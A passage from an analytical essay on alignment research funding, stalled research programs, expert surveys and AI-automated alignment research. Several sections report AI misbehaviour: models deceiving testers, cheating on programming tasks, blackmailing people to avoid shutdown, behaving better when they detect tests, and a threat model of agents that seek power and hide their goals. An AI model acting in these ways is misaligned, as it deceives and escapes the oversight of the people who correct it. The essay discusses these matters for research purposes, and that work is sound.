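MIRI is also involved again. Sam Eisenstat joined its staff in 2017, alongside Demski. Two years after parting with the team, MIRI was the charity that received the money for the Eisenstat program. MIRI's loss of hope in agent foundations made the work smaller and less secure for a time but did not end it. This outcome roughly matches Dewey's 2017 recommendation to fund enough of the research to find out whether it was more valuable than it looked.

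### Do funders learn from old grants?

Funders can only respond to a failure if they find out about it. In 2021 Nuño Sempere checked what had become of grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in late 2018 and early 2019. This fund pools donations and makes many small grants, often to individuals, and only some of them are for alignment research. Sempere left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and rated the other 23:

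| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Worse than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |

The grants Sempere couldn't judge accounted for 36% of the money, more than any other group. Depending on how many of them went well, between 26% and 52% of all the grants fell short. Sempere used public information and did not generally contact the grantees, so the fund may have known more. But another funder trying to learn from these grants would have faced the same uncertainty.

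Outside reviews of grants more often record where the money went than what it achieved. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, for instance, sorts 89 organizations by the problem they work on, based on a brief look at their websites. This helps applicants but does not show whether earlier grants to the same organizations achieved anything.

SFF's process makes it hard to see how much past failures affect its decisions. Its independent assessors change regularly. They consider the funders' priorities but may depart from them. New assessors are less likely to keep supporting a group out of habit, but they may not know why a similar project failed five years earlier. Nearly every entry in the 2026 list gives the purpose as "general support", so we can't tell whether a failure influenced the grant decision.

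Hardly any of the listed grants are explicitly for finding out why something failed. The closest in 2026 is a $46,000 grant for *The Inside Story of Leverage Research 1.0*, about an organization that mostly studied psychology. An alignment group could use general support to write up its negative results, but it would have to put that ahead of new research. A small grant specifically for a postmortem would remove that tradeoff and could cost very little compared with the program it examined.

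Some funders treat an unsolved problem as a reason to pay for more work. UK AISI wants better debate protocols and supports outside research through its Alignment Project. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research, including estimating rare misbehavior from a model's internals, which is close to what ARC is trying to do. Both funders are asking for progress on known obstacles, which is different from rewarding someone who reports that an obstacle can't be overcome.

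Individual grantmakers also back research that they expect to fail. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a $25,000 grant to an organization that supports basic research. The grantmaker thought some of this research had a low chance of succeeding but might be critical if more conventional methods didn't work, or if advanced AI took longer than expected to arrive. Dung and Mai make the same kind of argument for techniques with unusual weaknesses. Someone who funds research for this reason should not be too discouraged when a project produces nothing, because that was the most likely result from the start.

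### Do easier problems win the money?

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, who researches natural abstractions, argues that people who work on the hardest problems tend to leave the field or lose their funding. He imagines two newcomers with short grants. Alice spends a few months on ELK, comes to understand why it is hard, correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends his months on debate and gets small but tangible results, so he continues. If Alice had stayed, funders might correctly have noticed that she had no results and stopped paying her. They can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, but it is much harder to see whether that progress matters.

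To see how strong this effect could be, suppose 50 people start on a hard problem and 50 on an easier one. Each year, 60% of those remaining in the first group give up or lose their funding, compared with 10% in the second. After three years, about 3 people are still working on the hard problem and 36 on the easier one. The field would then look as if everyone thought the easier problem was more important, even if nobody had decided that.

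This process would also lose evidence. Alice now knows a good deal about why ELK is hard, but she has moved to another subject and has little reason to write down what she learned.

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation. He suspects that heads of AI companies favor safety advisers whose views are compatible with racing to build advanced AI. He also thinks many researchers see no way to begin on a hard problem, turn to something easier within seconds, and justify the switch afterwards. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc and giving them a community mostly separate from the present field. He believes they can make progress where others see no way to begin. That is a separate claim, and if it is wrong, the selection argument would apply to these recruits too.

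A critic who reviewed the essay on LessWrong a year later replied that much of what Wentworth complains about is "correct prioritization by tractability". People should leave a problem when further work on it is unlikely to achieve anything. Suppose the hard problem is worth 100 times as much to solve as the easier one, and a year's work has a 20% chance of solving the easier one. The hard problem is the better choice if a year's work has a 1% chance of solving it, but the worse choice if the chance is 0.1%. After a few unproductive months, neither Alice nor her funder can tell whether the chance is 1% or 0.1%.

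The critic also pointed out that the field was growing every year, including many approaches to agent foundations, and thought Wentworth was mainly complaining that other researchers didn't share his taste for methods from physics. Wentworth had already accepted that, under his selection model, the easy problems could be the right ones. The model explains only how a field could drift toward the wrong problems. His reasons for thinking alignment research has done so come from elsewhere, including Soares's 2022 survey of alignment plans.

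His examples are also less clear-cut than they seem. Debate is the easier problem in his story, but Beth Barnes stopped working on it after her team found an obstacle they couldn't get around, which makes her more like Alice than Bob. She also published what she learned, and other researchers later used it to design better protocols. So someone who leaves a hard problem can still help solve it if they explain why they left.

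MIRI's history only partly fits the argument. Open Philanthropy increased its support for a group working on very hard problems even though its advisers were unimpressed by most of the results. But MIRI had a long record in the field, close ties to its funders, and donors willing to support it as an organization. Demski and his colleagues fit Wentworth's story better, because once they left MIRI they had to apply for money with fewer of these advantages, which newcomers like Alice lack entirely.

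Both sides expect most researchers to end up on the easier problems, so counting how many people work on each problem can't settle the dispute. It would help to follow everyone who receives a first grant and record why they stop and whose funding continues. The most informative comparison would be between people with modest results and people with none who can explain exactly what blocked them. If funders renew the first group far more often, even when independent reviewers consider the second group's work equally valuable, that would support Wentworth's account of selection.

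Researchers would have to look again years later to learn whether the selection does any harm. If Wentworth is right, many results on the easier problems should have stopped being useful as AI became more capable, and some of the people who persisted with hard problems should have made real progress. If his critic is right, developers should still be using many of the easier results, and most of those who persisted should still be stuck. Funders could speed up the test by funding a random selection of borderline applications to continue work on hard problems, then comparing what the funded and unfunded applicants went on to do.

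## Have estimates of alignment's difficulty moved with the failures?

Failed programs have changed what researchers expect from particular methods much more than how hard they think alignment is. Researchers who have recently explained why they changed their minds about the overall difficulty mostly cite the behavior of current AI models or AI's growing ability to do research. The main exceptions are people at MIRI, who count their failed search for a theory of corrigibility as evidence that alignment is hard.

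The best way to check whether estimates have moved would be to ask the same researchers the same questions before and after a failure. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) covered most of the relevant programs, but it was a first round, so there are no earlier results to compare it with.

### What experts thought in early 2025

O'Brien and colleagues ran the survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, between December 2024 and March 2025. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part. Participants picked the fields they knew from a list covering 105 research areas, then rated two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

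- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to rank the 76 areas that had enough ratings. These are the areas closest to the stalled programs, with a more practical kind of interpretability for comparison:

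| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Raters | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 | 13 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 | 32 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 | 39 |
| Iterated amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 9 | 47 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 10 | 53 |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 | 59 |
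| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 | 60 |

The experts' tractability scores for these areas are all above 3, the neutral answer. But O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written important papers in each area, so many participants may have been rating their own field. A score just above neutral is not very encouraging if it comes from people who chose to work on the problem.

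The samples are too small to separate programs with close scores. Debate scored 0.25 higher than eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) on tractability, a gap that would have closed if one of ELK's eight raters had answered two points higher. Averages can also hide sharp disagreement. The published figures for feature and circuit analysis imply that at least one of its seven raters gave it the lowest possible score for importance and at least two gave it the highest.

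The survey closed before Google DeepMind published its negative results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so that disagreement was not a response to them. The ratings for debate and amplification came more than four years after Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments. Raters gave the two methods similar scores, as we would expect if they thought both shared an obstacle, but nobody asked them for their reasons.

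O'Brien and colleagues list ELK and amplification among the areas that may need more time and money than the survey asked about. That could explain a middling tractability score, but a rater might also give the same score to a problem that may be impossible to solve. A funder should treat the two cases very differently.

### Where people work

Staffing is a rougher sign of what people expect from a method, because jobs, grants and habit also influence what researchers work on. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates the number of full-time-equivalent researchers on each agenda. Its estimates are 100–200 for reverse engineering neural networks, 50–100 for SAEs and related methods, 30–60 for pragmatic interpretability, and 20–40 for extracting latent knowledge. For the kind of research ARC does, the estimate in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Heuristic explanations*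 is only 1–10.

So SAEs probably still had more researchers than the pragmatic approach nine months after Google DeepMind's team turned away from them. But the figure for pragmatic interpretability is doubtful, because the review's entry for miscellaneous interpretability research has the same estimate and the same ten names, including the philosopher David Chalmers. The reviewers may have copied one entry from the other.

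An agenda's name can also stay in use after the original work ends. Most of the outputs listed under latent knowledge are experiments on existing language models, such as training probes to detect lies, whereas ARC wanted a method that would work even in the worst case.

One year of staffing estimates can't show whether a failure led anyone to change agendas. The estimates do suggest that people don't simply choose the agendas experts find most promising. Reverse engineering has the largest staff of these agendas, but its closest match in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, feature and circuit analysis, ranked 60th out of 76.

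### Why researchers changed their minds

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, is unusual in putting numbers on his change of mind. At the start of 2024, he gave a 5–10% chance that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, would cause catastrophic misalignment by itself. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he lowered this to 1–5% because pretraining still seemed to produce predictors without goals of their own, even in much larger models.

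He gave no new figures for two larger risks from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. In 2024 he had put a 10–15% chance on this training accidentally bringing out a catastrophically misaligned persona. He had put 20–25% on a separate danger from training models on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Power and resources help with almost any such task, so the training could produce an agent that seeks them and hides its real goals.

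By late 2025 developers had seen misaligned personas, but only ones that were easy to catch, partly because the models wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning. Developers had done little training of the second kind. Hubinger wants to study it in advance with "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately misalign in an artificial setting so they can measure whether a remedy works. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* compares them to the fruit flies used in biology.

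Hubinger thinks highly of current models, and would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a typical person would. But he considers this weak evidence about future models, because people can still understand what today's models do and correct the mistakes they find. Debate and amplification are meant for models that people can't oversee this way, so in his view developers have not yet faced the problem those programs were trying to solve.

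Jan Leike, who also leads alignment research at Anthropic, was more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). In 2025, the first models companies trained with a lot of reinforcement learning had worried him enough to write an internal memo. OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in tests, for example, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks. By the end of the year, he thought the memo had been too pessimistic.

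His main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI system tries to get a model to misbehave and another judges the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than the models Anthropic had released four months earlier, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better still. Fairly simple additions to the training data had almost eliminated behavior such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down.

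Models may behave better in audits because they recognize that they are being tested, as Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did. Leike thinks this explains only a small part of the improvement. When Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, the final model was less aware and less misaligned. Leike could not say whether the same was true of other companies' models.

People can agree on such results and still disagree about how much they matter. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that alignment is very hard, and a 90% chance that current models would behave well if it isn't. If they would have only a 30% chance of behaving well when alignment is very hard, seeing good behavior lowers our 50% estimate to 25%. If they would have an 80% chance, seeing good behavior lowers it only to 47%. Hubinger's argument implies something close to the second calculation.

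Leike agrees that nobody has solved the problem of supervising AI that people can't understand. He is optimistic because he thinks researchers only need to build an AI system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. That system could then work on aligning superintelligence. Researchers should be able to follow the system's work, because alignment research is their own field.

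Leike also reports that Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to improve supervision on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear way to check an answer, and made little progress. The team doesn't know why, but its best guess is that careful reasoning doesn't help much on the fuzzy tasks where it has reliable answers, so its methods had nothing to improve. Automated alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task, but despite this failure Leike expects to get around much of the difficulty by finding measurable versions of research problems, or by having AI try many ideas and keeping the best.

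In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he used to think about how hard it would be for people to align superintelligence without AI help. He now considers that the wrong question. If people could build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could also build an AI that can do research at the level of top human experts, since that should be no harder. That AI could then speed up the rest of the work, and it might succeed where people alone would fail.

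| Researcher | What changed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Less worried about pretraining, but still expects alignment may be very hard | Behavior of larger models |
| Leike | More optimistic than ever before | Behavior of current models, and AI's progress at research |
| Carlsmith | Stopped judging difficulty by what people could do alone | AI may be able to do the research |

None of the three gives a failed program as the main reason. Hubinger still lists interpretability and better supervision methods among the most important things to work on, and thinks models may now be capable enough to get some of those methods started.

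Researchers have reacted differently when a failure concerned their own method. Barnes stopped working on debate after finding an obstacle, and Google DeepMind's team moved away from SAEs after testing them. Both had learned something specific about whether a method would work. A failure is much weaker evidence about the whole problem for a researcher who, like Leike, can see several other routes.

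Good news about current models doesn't settle how worried to be about alignment either. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

### Did the stalled programs get too little effort?

If a program stalled only because few people worked on it, much more effort should revive it. Christiano's argument that society has spent very little on alignment makes this plausible. The effort is still small relative to the AI industry. The shallow review puts safety teams at less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies.

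AI can now do some of the missing work. Leike writes that by early 2026 Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code. In an informal poll at Anthropic a few months earlier, managers of alignment teams said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner went further and let AI agents do the research. They chose ten well-known failures, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs (sycophancy), and obeying disguised harmful requests (jailbreaks). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score, and tried again. The agents could read each other's results.

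On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% on a test has achieved half of the possible improvement. For each failure, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five tests. This mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the others. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

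The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also improved results on tests the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The check on general abilities was fairly loose, though. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five of them, without triggering a rejection.

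Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favored the agents, because the human researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Taking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. But it also matters that those attempts were cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computing power for training the models, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than one researcher's eight-hour day.

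Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. If the main shortage had been good ideas, the runs given an expert's suggestion should have done better. In these failures, people seem to have mainly lacked time to try things.

The agents still relied heavily on earlier human research. All of them could read a survey of the literature before they began. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they tried this only once. 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy followed an approach published in 2023. Agent foundations has no supply of methods that already work fairly well and only need adjusting.

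The larger limitation is that every failure in the study came with tests that could show whether a method worked. Chen and colleagues contrast these failures with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge and scalable oversight, the field that includes debate and amplification. So their results support the "too little effort" explanation for problems that researchers can already measure, but they didn't test that explanation on the stalled programs.

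A smaller experiment is closer to Leike's plan, because the AI researcher was weaker than the model it was trying to align. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 used the same kind of audit to choose its training data, so the score may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

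### Which stalled problems could AI retry?

AI systems can now prove major open theorems, so retrying some stalled theory takes much less effort. Carlsmith's essay helps identify where retrying with AI is most likely to work. He is fairly optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, but more worried about conceptual research, where people can only judge an answer by thinking about it, as in philosophy.

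ARC's matching sampling principle is a good candidate. AI could propose algorithms for estimating a network's average output, and researchers could measure whether those algorithms beat random sampling. Mechanistic anomaly detection is a worse candidate, because nobody has yet stated it as a precise conjecture. AI could help find the right statement, but people would have to judge whether it captured what they wanted.

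Corrigibility has both kinds of difficulty. AI might quickly produce the 20 or so papers that one of MIRI's critics asked for, each proving when corrigibility is possible under different assumptions, but someone would still need to decide which assumptions describe real AI systems. Debate has a similar problem, since proving more theorems won't show how many important questions have stable arguments.

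If AI made it easy to retry a problem, the retry would be useful even if it failed. In the earlier illustration, the chance that the problem was solvable had fallen to 40% after ten person-years without success. If AI then supplied the equivalent of another 90 person-years, that work would have a 20% chance of producing a solution. If it didn't, the chance that the problem is solvable would fall to 25%, and Christiano's objection that hardly anyone had tried would be much weaker.

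But that calculation assumes that AI's work is as varied as that of many different people. One reader of Leike's post argued in a comment that science corrects itself because independent groups make different mistakes and criticize each other. Copies of one model, or a few closely related models, may all make the same mistake, and perhaps nobody could notice it. Thousands of attempts by similar AI agents could then be as uninformative as repeated failures of the same few approaches are in Wu's model.

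Chen and colleagues saw some of this narrowing. Of the agents' methods for reducing power seeking, 95% used the same broad type of training. When the researchers made agents submit only ideas that another model judged new, the agents did at least as well on the tests they were optimizing. In separate audits, the new method was much better at reducing power seeking but worse at reducing sycophancy.
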